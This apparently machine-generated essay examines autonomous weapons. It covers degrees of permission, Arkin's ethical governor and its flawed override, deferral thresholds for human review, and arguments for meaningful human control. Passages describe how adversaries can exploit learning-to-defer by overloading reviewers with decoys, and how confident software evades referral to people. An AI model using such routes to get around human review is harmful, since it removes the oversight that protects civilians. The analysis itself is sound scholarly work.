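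It is unclear whether sparing the bather is supererogatory, meaning good beyond the call of duty. Hurka explains supererogation as fulfilling a duty at significant sacrifice to oneself, when one was permitted to avoid the sacrifice. A soldier who spares an enemy may put his comrades at risk, since the enemy might shoot them the next day. His mercy is harder to praise without reservation because they bear part of the risk.

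Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the second case in *Army of None* (2018). He was with a sniper team on a mountain in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked slowly around them with some goats. They later realised she had been reporting their position by radio, and fighters soon arrived. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, because it sets no minimum age and a person who spots for the enemy is taking part in the fighting. When the team later discussed what they should do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her, and Scharre is certain it would have been wrong.

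"Lawful but wrong" combines two complete verdicts from different sets of rules, so this case is weaker evidence for degrees of permission than it first appears. The law may have permitted the shot, but morality forbade it. Averaging the verdicts into "somewhat permissible" would misdescribe both and suggest that a little more military advantage might have made it acceptable to kill her. The legal verdict is also less certain than Scharre implies, because the team could have moved or detained her. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, force against civilians who join the fighting should not exceed what is actually necessary, although some military lawyers deny that this is binding.

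The case shows the risk of programming an autonomous weapon with only the legal minimum. A weapon that matched a radio signal to a person and fired on her could be acting within its rules, so the designers would have to add the moral prohibition separately, as a firm limit.

In a third, invented case, a commander has found a launcher beside a farmhouse with two people inside. He expects that a strike would kill both, and his legal adviser reasonably concludes that this isn't excessive for such a target. The launcher will probably have moved to open ground in ten minutes. If he waits, he must keep the weapon overhead, which leaves one of his patrols without air cover. The adviser thinks the patrol's safety makes waiting impracticable, so the law doesn't require it. A more careful commander looks at the map, sees that the patrol can shelter in a ditch, and waits.

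The idea that permission comes in degrees explains the most in this case. The two commanders agree on the law and perhaps on the facts, but differ in how much risk they will accept to spare two people. Norcross (2006), discussing theories that require only a good enough outcome, notes that the line between right and wrong may depend on how much sacrifice an option requires and how much good it would do. If the ditch is safe, waiting requires almost no sacrifice, and a commander who strikes at once does something lawful but morally wrong. If the patrol would be badly exposed, striking at once may be permitted and waiting may be admirable. The boundary between these cases is probably vague. The commander's two questions, how much danger the patrol faces and how much the farmhouse faces, capture this in a way that no single figure for permissibility would.

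### The objection that a weapon either fires or does not

An engineer may object that degrees of permission make no practical difference. The weapon either fires or doesn't, so the software has to turn any degrees of permission that philosophers identify into a yes or a no.

The objection is a good argument against using a permissibility score directly to decide whether to fire. It also supports keeping permission itself binary, since a rule that has to stop a crew needs a threshold. But the decision to fire is the last of many, and most of the earlier ones have more than two options.

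A crew may have to check more carefully before a strike when the wrong they might commit is more serious. Mistaking a lorry for a launcher on an empty road might kill one driver, while mistaking a crowded bus for a troop carrier might kill 50 people. Both mistakes would be wrong, but a rule that only classed mistaken strikes as forbidden would require the same check in each case. A crew can rely on a rough estimate of who is nearby if the expected harm is well below the permitted limit, but they need a much better one if it is close.

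Degrees also matter when a crew chooses among lawful options. It may be able to use a smaller warhead, approach from another side or strike further along the road, and several of these may be permitted. In an example from Norcross, a man must choose among buttons numbered from 0 to 99. The higher the number, the more a victim suffers, and pressing nothing would be slightly worse for her than pressing 99. He presses 99. He could have pressed 0 just as easily, so it would be absurd for him to claim that he helped her because pressing nothing would have been worse. Similarly, a crew that drops its second-largest bomb can't defend the choice by saying that the largest would have done more harm. The legal duty to minimise harm to civilians already requires some of this comparison, and moral reasons can call for more.

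The crew may also hold fire or ask someone, and here the seriousness of possible mistakes can outweigh the chance of getting the best result. Hurka discusses a case by Frank Jackson in which a doctor has three treatments. One would cure the patient completely and another would kill him, but the doctor can't tell them apart. The third is safe and would cure him almost entirely. The doctor should give the third, even though it is certainly not the best. Peter Graham's explanation is that a conscientious person minimises the expected seriousness of the wrong she does. Suppose two half-covered vehicles are on the road, one a launcher and one a lorry, and the crew can't tell which is which. Blowing a hole in the empty road ahead would stop both until a patrol arrives. The crew should plainly do this, even though destroying the launcher would certainly be better.

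Lazar has objected that Graham's rule handles permissions badly. In self-defence, for instance, a person may be allowed to take risks that the rule forbids. So the rule can't be the whole account of when a crew may fire. It still gives a good reason to hold fire or ask when one possible error is much worse than the other and little would be lost by waiting. How to build a machine that does this is a separate problem.

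How much blame and punishment are fitting for an unlawful strike depends on the degree of the violation. A crew that killed one bystander when the target justified none and a crew that knowingly killed 40 have both broken the rule on proportionality, but courts and commanders need to treat them very differently. They can't do that if the log records only that a limit was exceeded.

Those who carry out a permitted strike may still owe something to the people it harms. Bernard Williams used the story of Agamemnon, who has to either kill his daughter or abandon the Greek expedition to Troy, to argue that a person can do something terrible whichever way he chooses. Philosophers dispute whether such conflicts occur, but however that dispute is settled, if a crew rightly fires at a launcher and kills the farm worker beside it, his family is owed an explanation and help. American forces in Iraq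 and Afghanistan made condolence payments to families without admitting fault.

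## How a machine can hold back or pass a case on

An autonomous weapon will meet some doubtful cases when no person can answer, so its designers have to decide in advance when it will hold fire. When the radio link works, the software can also pass the case to a person, which engineers call deferral. While it waits for the answer, the weapon performs a holding action, such as circling, tracking the possible target or withdrawing.

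### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, produced the first worked design for a weapon that can withhold fire. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year, $300,000 grant. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, describes the result as an artificial "conscience" that confines a robot's actions to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit his group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

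The design dates from 2007 and the prototype from 2009. At its centre is an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It is a separate piece of software between the controller, which proposes actions, and the weapons. It considers an attack only if someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility. It then makes four checks in a fixed order:

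1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? The sensing software attaches a level of certainty to each object, and planners set the required level before the mission.
2. Would the attack break any prohibition? One is enough to stop it.
3. Does a rule of engagement oblige the robot to attack this target?
4. Is there a weapon, and a position to release it from, that would keep the harm to civilians acceptable?

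If the identification is too uncertain, the robot does not attack but may manoeuvre for a better look. If the attack would break a prohibition, the governor blocks it and reports which one, so that the planning software or a commander can look for another option. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

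Arkin's group ran the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited engaging an identified target near a cultural landmark. American forces held fire in a similar real case in 2006. The rule was arguably stricter than the law, which protects the cemetery but not the fighters standing in it.

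In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out every attack, and the mission's rules required the robot to engage convoys, so the governor then estimated the harm to civilians. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries each release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable in a table with five levels of military necessity and four of collateral damage. At the lowest level of necessity the table allows no collateral damage, and at the highest it allows even "high" damage. If the harm is too great, the governor tries the next weapon, and if every weapon fails, the robot holds fire. In this scenario, it found a position for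 a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

This procedure stops at the first weapon that passes. In the prototype's invented data, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered them within 20 feet. Because the bomb passed, the software never evaluated the missile. Few commanders would accept a 20% chance, but the duty to minimise harm to civilians requires someone to compare the two weapons.

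### Where the degrees go

The governor's final output is a variable called "permission to fire" that is either true or false. Earlier steps work in degrees when they assess certainty, necessity and damage and search for the least harmful position. The threshold and the table then turn these degrees into a yes or a no, so a target just below the required certainty gets the same answer as one that is almost certainly a farmhouse.

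The third check makes the governor more cautious than the law. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should use lethal force only when it is permitted and the mission's rules also require it. The robot therefore doesn't carry out a lawful attack unless someone has ordered it, at least indirectly, which keeps it out of many grey-zone cases.

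The table doesn't solve the problem of proportionality. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate. In Arkin's prototype, people made that judgement by rating the military necessity of the targets and deciding how much damage each level could justify. Arkin's group also assumed that sensing software would eventually identify targets accurately and report its own uncertainty. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) disputes this assumption, because even people find it very hard to tell fighters from civilians in wars where fighters wear no uniform. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter at the first check, the later checks apply the rules for fighters to him.

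### The operator's override

Operators can stop a strike more easily than they can force one. One operator can stop a strike at once from the console. To force a strike that the governor has blocked, two authorised people have to send separate codes after the system has shown them each rule they would break. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues don't recommend forcing a strike and suggest it may be wise to leave the option out entirely, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Not firing would also harm people if the vehicle on the village road is a launcher and rockets are falling on the town. But the crew could still strike with another weapon under their own control, so leaving the option out seems right.

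The override logic that Arkin and colleagues give is flawed because it reverses whatever the governor has set, turning a yes into a no and a no into a yes. Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator presses stop. The vehicle then drives up to a hospital, and on its next cycle the governor changes its setting to no. If the operator's override is still active, it turns that no into a yes. The rule about two codes would prevent this only if the software treated stopping and forcing as separate commands. A safe stop command has to produce a no whatever the governor's setting.

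There is no sign that the US military adopted the design. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had handed in the project and received little or no feedback.

### What others have built since

Most of the governor's successors are not weapons. Arkin rebuilt it for healthcare, to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" has a robot simulate the outcome of each possible action before it acts. In the test problem, a person may be about to walk into a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) checks such software with formal methods, which examine every state the program can reach. One property it checks is that the robot takes an action that lands it in the hole only if every alternative would also end with a person or the robot in the hole, or with the person in a collision. The proof covers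 how the robot chooses among predicted outcomes, but not whether the predictions are right or the sensors have detected the hole.

More recent designs allow more degrees of permission. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous risk estimate with a check against explicit rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises earlier governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. A weapon with such a total could address the accumulation problem by taking account of the risk of a whole series of strikes as well as of each one.

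Another approach leaves the decision to people and has software mark only what they may not attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, the Australian Athena AI. It uses image recognition to look for non-combatants, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols such as a red cross, and alerts the operator that these are not targets. It also displays a confidence level, and the developers want operators trained to know when to cross-check its results.

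Software that marks only protected people and objects limits the damage from some errors. If it wrongly marks a launcher as protected, the crew may lose a target. If it misses a wounded man, the crew knows no less than it would without the software. But a crew that gets used to the marks may start to assume that anyone unmarked has been cleared as a target, and may then kill a wounded man the software missed.

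Athena AI's role has since widened. Athena AI (2023) advertised its product as a way to "speed up sensor to effector links", or shorten the time between detecting something and striking it. Defense Advancement, reporting the company's sale to the American firm SightLine, lists fire control among the product's uses. Athena AI's co-founder Stephen Bornstein says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that people must still authorise strikes and that the software can call for a "wave-off" if a civilian enters the strike radius. He also says that a test with Australian soldiers who direct air strikes produced faster and more lawful decisions. There is less independent support for these benefits. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports 2024 experiments in which the Athena system had no significant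 effect, good or bad, on whether people chose to shoot in simple scenes.

Like the governor, some systems estimate collateral damage, but they give the estimate to people as advice. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimation among the tools on Palantir's targeting platform, alongside tools that identify and track objects.

### Hard and soft constraints in software

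Engineers also speak of hard and soft constraints, but in software the terms describe whether a program may break a constraint to serve its other goals. It may never break a hard constraint, whatever it would gain, while breaking a soft one incurs a penalty that the program weighs against those goals.

If designers make "do not strike an ambulance" a soft constraint with a penalty of 20, software that assigns a target a value of 25 would strike an ambulance to destroy that target. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would work only until someone assigned a target a higher value. Legal prohibitions therefore belong among the hard constraints. Avoiding damage to the road surface can be a soft constraint, because a crew may reasonably accept a crater in exchange for destroying a launcher.

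A hard constraint depends on the information it is given. Arkin's cemetery rule applied because the statement "the target is near a cultural landmark" was true in the simulation. If a village shrine is missing from the map, the software treats that statement as false and the rule doesn't apply. For something a camera has to recognise, such as an ambulance, the software has only a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the ban on striking ambulances applies. If the threshold is 50%, a vehicle that is 40% likely to be an ambulance is not protected by the rule. Designers should set the threshold very low, since the ban is meant to make such strikes almost impossible.

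The software must also always have an action available that breaks no hard constraint, or it will have no lawful option left. A weapon in the air therefore needs a safe way to break off an attack and somewhere harmless to come down.

### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

The governor has two answers, and a weapon that can ask a person needs a third. The standard treatment comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) lets the machine reject a character and leave it to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong reading, 0 for a correct one and 0.1 for a rejection. If the machine's best guess has probability q of being correct, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 1 − q. The machine should answer only if 1 − q is less than 0.1, which means q must be above 0.9. A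 smaller penalty for rejection raises that threshold, so the machine makes fewer mistakes but people have more characters to read.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, however well the person would handle the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) and called their method learning to defer. Developers train the software on a person's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can hand over the cases that person handles better. If an operator is good at recognising covered loads but poor with night-time heat images, the software should send the operator a covered lorry and judge a heat image itself, even when it is less sure about the heat image.

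An enemy can also exploit deferral. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed that small deliberate changes to the input can send cases to the wrong decision-maker or overload an expert, and they proposed a training method with guarantees against such attacks. On a battlefield, the enemy could use decoys to keep the operator busy while a real launcher passes. Learning to defer also needs many records of how a particular person judged similar cases, and armed forces will rarely have these for real strikes.

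### Three choices on the village road

The two-way threshold of about 0.95 assumed that the crew had only two options, to strike or let the vehicle go. Now suppose the weapon can also ask a reviewer. As before, a wrongful strike costs 20, a missed launcher costs 1, and p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. The reviewer wrongly approves 5% of lorries and wrongly rejects 20% of launchers. Asking costs 0.1, which covers the delay and the reviewer's time. The expected costs are:

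Strike: 20(1 − p)

Hold: p

Ask: 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 20 + p × 0.2 × 1 = 1.1 − 0.8p

Holding has a lower expected loss than asking if p < 1.1 − 0.8p, which means 1.8p < 1.1, or p below about 0.61. Striking has a lower expected loss than asking if 20 − 20p < 1.1 − 0.8p, which means 18.9 < 19.2p, or p above about 0.98. The weapon should therefore hold when p is below 0.61, ask when it is between 0.61 and 0.98, and strike when it is above 0.98.

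| Probability of a launcher | Strike | Ask | Hold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 16.8 | 0.97 | 0.16 | Hold |
| 0.69 | 6.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | Ask |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.96 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.99 | Strike |

The probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is 0.16 where 2% of heavy vehicles are launchers, and 0.69 where 20% are. At 0.16, the vehicle is so likely to be a lorry that the reviewer's mistakes would outweigh the benefit of asking. At 0.69, a crew without a reviewer would let the vehicle go, but asking a reviewer gives the crew a chance of a justified strike. At 0.96, the crew would have struck without a reviewer, but should ask now that it has one.

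If the machine asks a reviewer about a vehicle with a 0.69 probability of being a launcher, the strike goes ahead only if the reviewer approves, and approval raises that probability to about 0.97. Of the 260 flagged vehicles in the area with more launchers, the reviewer would approve strikes on 144 launchers and 4 lorries, so four drivers would still die.

The bands depend heavily on the reviewer's error rate. A reviewer who never made a mistake would be worth asking at any probability from 0.10 to 0.995, which would include the vehicle at 0.16. One who wrongly approved 20% of lorries would be worth asking only from about 0.85. At 0.69, the weapon should hold if the reviewer wrongly approves more than about 7% of lorries. The 5% rate is easiest to believe if the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred image of a half-covered vehicle may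 make the same mistakes as the software. Reviewers may also approve too readily, which would raise the lower limit of the asking band. If time pressure pushed the penalty for asking above about 0.71, no case would be worth asking about.

These numbers are illustrative, and a legal prohibition overrides them. If the vehicle is an ambulance full of wounded, the software has to remove a strike from its options before it compares them, and a reviewer's approval can't restore it.

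### When the software is confidently wrong

The bands work only if the software's p is roughly right. The main objection to deferral is therefore that the machine has to flag its own doubtful cases. It refers a case to a person when its confidence is middling, but its confidence is least reliable on objects unlike those in its training data. An unfamiliar farm machine may score 0.99 as a launcher, in which case the machine won't refer it to anyone.

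Research on ordinary classifiers supports the objection. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks were often overconfident, but that a simple correction, fitted on separate data of the same kind, fixed most of the problem. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested such methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Calibration got worse with every method as the difference grew.

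*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are unreliable, so extra software that uses them to send every unfamiliar input to a person may miss some. Many of these methods treat an uncertain classifier as the sign of an unfamiliar input. But a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may be quite sure that an aeroplane is a dog, if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, but an unfamiliar thing can lie close by, as a covered lorry with a crane probably would, and a familiar one can lie far away.

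Wood and Rebera (2026) add in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that users of such software often can't see how it reaches its results. A commander may therefore be unable to keep the weapon away from conditions that cause it to make errors, because nobody knows which conditions those are.

Developers test the software on footage it has not seen, but they can only use footage they thought to collect. When Inside Unmanned Systems asked how Athena's models handle uncertainty, Bornstein mentioned tests on unseen data and training in many adverse environments, but gave no error rates.

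Even software that passes cases to a human reviewer can pass on the wrong ones. The detector described earlier shows "90%" on a road where only 2% of heavy vehicles are launchers. The true probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is 0.16, so the weapon should hold. Because the score falls in the band for asking a human, the reviewer gets all 116 flagged vehicles and approves about 14 launchers and 5 lorries. About a quarter of the approved strikes would hit lorries, although the weapon passed on every case and the reviewer was as accurate as before.

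A crew could respond to the objection by asking about every strike, however confident the software is. At a true probability of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.11 higher from asking than from striking. But if the software gives 0.99 for an unfamiliar vehicle whose true probability is 0.16, asking lowers the expected loss by 15.8. On these figures, it is better to ask every time if more than about one in 150 of the software's confident cases are mistakes of that kind. Few developers could show that their software stays below such a low rate on a new battlefield, so the upper band should usually be empty where lorries and launchers share a road. The case for always asking is weaker for a warship's close-in gun, because the crew has only seconds to react and such mistakes are rarer on an empty sea.

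When the weapon can't consult a person, protection has to come from limits that don't depend on the software's confidence. The commander can restrict the area, time and type of target, as with any weapon that works without a radio link. He can also have the weapon hold fire if a preset condition fails, for example if the weather differs from that in the tests. These limits don't make the software better at recognising its own mistakes, so the objection succeeds against a commander who launches on thin information because the weapon "will ask if it isn't sure". It doesn't count against adding a reviewer to a launch that was already justified.

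The software can also be confident and correct in a case that still needs human judgement. Wood and Rebera note that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants but miss the factors that raise doubt about whether to attack them. The German soldier whom Robert Graves saw taking a bath was a lawful target. Good software would have given that identification a score near 1, so a rule that refers only uncertain identifications to a person would not have referred his case.

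## Why a doubtful case should go to a person, and which rules require it

The case for referring a doubtful vehicle to a person has so far rested on accuracy. The reviewer for the village road was worth asking because he wrongly approved only 5% of lorries. If software became more accurate than any reviewer, the same calculation would give the crew no reason to ask. A crew also learns nothing by asking a person to confirm the identity of the German soldier in his bath once software has correctly identified him.

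Lawyers and philosophers also argue for involving a person because the law of war addresses people, because hard cases call for a kind of judgement that machines may lack, and because somebody has to answer for a wrongful death. Any of these arguments might support requiring a person's approval for every strike or only for doubtful ones. The difference matters because requiring it for every strike would rule out the automatic fire of a warship's close-in guns, which have only seconds to react.

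### The law addresses people

The ICRC's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war places its duties on states and people, not on machines.
2. Those duties include assessing whether an attack is lawful.
3. Only those who bear a duty can carry it out.
4. So people must assess every attack.

Few people dispute the opening premise, which appears almost word for word in *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade. The ICRC points to the content of the rules as the basis for the duty to assess. Maurer, its president in 2021, argued in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* that the rules require "context-specific judgements by combatants", and asked how a weapon would spare injured soldiers when nobody is there to see that they are out of the fight.

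The weak premise is that only the person who bears a duty can carry it out. A taxpayer must file a correct return but may let software do the sums, whereas a juror must reach a verdict and may not send someone else instead. The law of war also places its duties on people, so the question is whether assessing an attack is more like filing a tax return or serving on a jury.

A commander must correctly identify what is under the cover, but Article 57 leaves him free to choose his tools, as Sari argues. Deciding whether the expected deaths would be excessive is more like reaching a jury's verdict, because people have to make the judgement themselves. In the last week of the Geneva talks, the British delegation pointed out that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*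 (2026), a machine-made transcript. If nobody has looked at a system's estimate of those effects, it isn't what anyone expected, so a person has to be involved in the judgement.

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, criticises the view of soldiers behind arguments like the ICRC's. He says critics compare machines with someone who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends, while real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than soldiers do. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a person involved to reduce mistakes. It is weaker against an argument about duties, because a juror's friend might well reach better verdicts but still may not take the juror's place.

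If the argument is sound, it applies to every attack, easy or hard, but it doesn't require a person to look at each target. The ICRC told the Geneva talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A commander who knows that only enemy warships are in a closed stretch of sea can meet that requirement when he activates the weapon.

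The commander on the village road assessed the launch on the assumption that no civilian lorries used the road. When a half-covered vehicle appears that may be a lorry, the attack is no longer the one he assessed, and the weapon should hold fire unless someone assesses it again. Doubt is a sign that the earlier assessment no longer applies, but not a reliable one. When software confidently mistakes a farm machine for a launcher, the commander's assessment no longer applies either, but nothing alerts the crew.

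### Judgement that rules and training lack

A different argument concerns what a person can do that a machine can't:

1. Some attacks turn on a feature of the situation that nobody foresaw.
2. A rule covers only what its author foresaw, and a trained model is reliable only on cases like those in its training data.
3. A person can notice an unforeseen feature and see why it matters.
4. So attacks that turn on such a feature should go to a person.

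*The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Elliot Winter, 2020) divides the task of telling lawful targets from protected ones into observation, recognition and judgement. Suppose a weapon sees a burnt-out rocket launcher that a farmer is towing to a scrapyard. Software trained on launchers may correctly identify it with 0.99 confidence. A launcher is military by nature, but the law also requires that destroying an object offer a definite military advantage, and destroying scrap offers none. A soldier who saw the tow rope would hold fire, even without training on such a case.

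Developers can reply that they will add a rule for towed launchers, but they can do so only once somebody has thought of it, and the next surprise will be something else. A better reply is that the premise about training is out of date. General-purpose models trained on huge amounts of text and images now cope with many situations that nobody listed for them, and one of them might well notice the rope. A commander would still need to know how often it does, and testers can't easily collect a fair sample of surprises. Nobody has a reliable error rate for an operator's good sense either, and he may not exercise much of it in 90 seconds.

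Software can't be trusted to recognise a surprise. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify combatants and still miss the reasons for doubt, and this applies to the scrap launcher too. So although the argument appears to send only surprising cases to a person, in practice it supports having a person look at every strike on a road, near a village, or wherever else people live and work. It supports much less human review on an empty sea, where surprises are less likely.

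*The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, 2016) makes an argument that would hold even if machines judged well. It compares an attacker's power over people in a war zone with the power of a public authority. An official who has discretion must use it, and may not decide every application in advance by a rigid rule without considering the individual. Lieblich and Benvenisti find a similar duty in the law of war, which requires constant care to spare civilians. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made before the individual came into view, so nobody has considered whether he should be an exception.

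An artillery commander considers the particular target before the crew fires, whereas the person who activates an autonomous weapon considers only a type of target. This is one reply to the objection that soldiers also follow orders fixed in advance and that an artillery crew doesn't reconsider a shell in flight.

Administrative law itself supports a softer version. In 1970 Britain's highest court allowed a ministry to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25, provided it remained willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. By analogy, a commander could apply a general rule to rocket launchers as long as someone remained willing to consider evidence that a particular vehicle was different. A person would then be involved only in doubtful cases. But the lorry driver, unlike a grant applicant, has no way to address the weapon above him, so somebody or something else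 has to notice that his case is unusual.

### Someone must be answerable

Campaigners and philosophers often put the demand for a person in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Much of its appeal comes from an argument about responsibility:

1. When a weapon wrongly kills someone, a person should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to make a person answer only if he had enough control and understanding.
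3. If a weapon selects its target alone, nobody may have had enough of either.
4. So people must keep that control and understanding.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known account of how much human control is enough, and it sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that they are responsible for it.

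Neither condition mentions a person at the controls, because having one there does not ensure that either condition is met. On the village road, the commander's reason for striking is that the vehicle fires rockets at the town. If the software responds to a long cab and a hot engine, tracking fails, because those features only tend to accompany his reason and a lorry will also trigger the software. Tracing fails if the commander believes that a score of 90% means nine flagged vehicles in ten are launchers, when on this road it means about one in six. Adding an operator who gets a blurred picture with five seconds left and presses "approve" puts a person in the loop, but the software still responds to the wrong features and the person responsible still doesn't understand it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes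 the blame for a system that he barely controlled.

Nathan Wood (2023), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps*, objects to treating autonomous weapons as a single class with a single problem, because the systems differ so much. The point is fair, since a commander who sends a radar-hunting Harpy over a city hospital's weather radar is clearly responsible for what it does. Some of the responsibility gap also exists without autonomy. War crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, so a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake with a rifle commits no crime, and possibly no one else does either.

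When a person makes the decision, an inquiry or a bereaved family can ask that person why the vehicle looked like a launcher. This is worth something even if they deserve no punishment, though less than is sometimes claimed, because people are not always good at reporting why they acted.

Someone must be answerable for every strike, whether the case is easy or doubtful, and a well-informed commander who chose a suitable weapon can often be answerable without seeing the target. The need for answerability is a reason to refer a doubtful case to a second person only if that person would have the time and information to actually make the decision. Referring a case to an operator just to have a name on it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the commander and the designers can then blame the operator.

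### A role that varies with the weapon

All three arguments support some human involvement in every attack and closer involvement in some, which suggests a graded requirement. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose one in *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law. The "empty box" is meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the Geneva group agreed in 2018 that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but that agreement went no further because even supporters of meaningful human control differed over what it requires.

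They want human control to do three jobs. A person should catch malfunctions before they hurt civilians, should be someone whom the law can hold to account, and should bring moral agency to decisions about life and death. How much control these jobs need depends on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon behaves. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which looks like this on the village road:

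| Level | What the person does | On the village road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The operator studies the road and picks out the vehicle himself |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that the software lists | The software marks three vehicles and the operator selects one |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that the software has selected | The weapon strikes only if the operator approves |
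| 4 | Can veto the attack for a limited time | The weapon strikes unless the operator objects |
| 5 | Takes no part once the weapon is active | The weapon strikes on a match |

Levels 3 and 4 differ more than their wording suggests. If the radio link drops before the operator answers, the weapon holds fire at level 3 and strikes at level 4. When the link is intermittent, a change from one level to the other may decide what happens to the driver.

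Amoroso and Tamburrini make the strictest human control the default and allow less only for agreed exceptions. Guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles are the obvious candidate for level 4. This default sensibly requires a military that wants less human involvement to explain what about the weapon and its use makes that safe. A jammed communications link is not an adequate reason, because it does not make less human involvement any safer.

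However, the scheme sorts weapons and missions, not individual targets. A civilian aircraft that strays towards a warship is a doubtful case, but it falls within a category assigned a low level of human control, so the crew can only veto an attack. Armed forces would also mostly classify their own missions, and would be under pressure to treat new ones as similar to missile defence. These problems don't defeat the scheme, but they are reasons to consider a simpler rule where a misclassified weapon would do the most harm.

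### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants such a rule for autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording that would prohibit, in all circumstances, developing or using any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people.

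The main reason is that the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not risk serious violations, against civilians and also against fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier's legal status can change within seconds, while a tank remains a military target. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, notes in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026) that a fighter may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its shot. He also objects that these weapons reduce a human being to data. The ICRC adds that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them, and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort.

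After the November conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a specific prohibition. Besides the reasons in the working paper, a flat ban has the practical advantage that nobody has to sort the doubtful cases. A weapon that looks for people carrying rifles will find a shepherd guarding his flock, a soldier walking over to surrender with his rifle still on its strap, and a wounded man lying next to his. Under a graded scheme, somebody must decide which conditions make the weapon acceptable and then judge, under fire, whether they hold. A ban removes the need for both judgements, and lets other states check a weapon's target profile without knowing how it was used.

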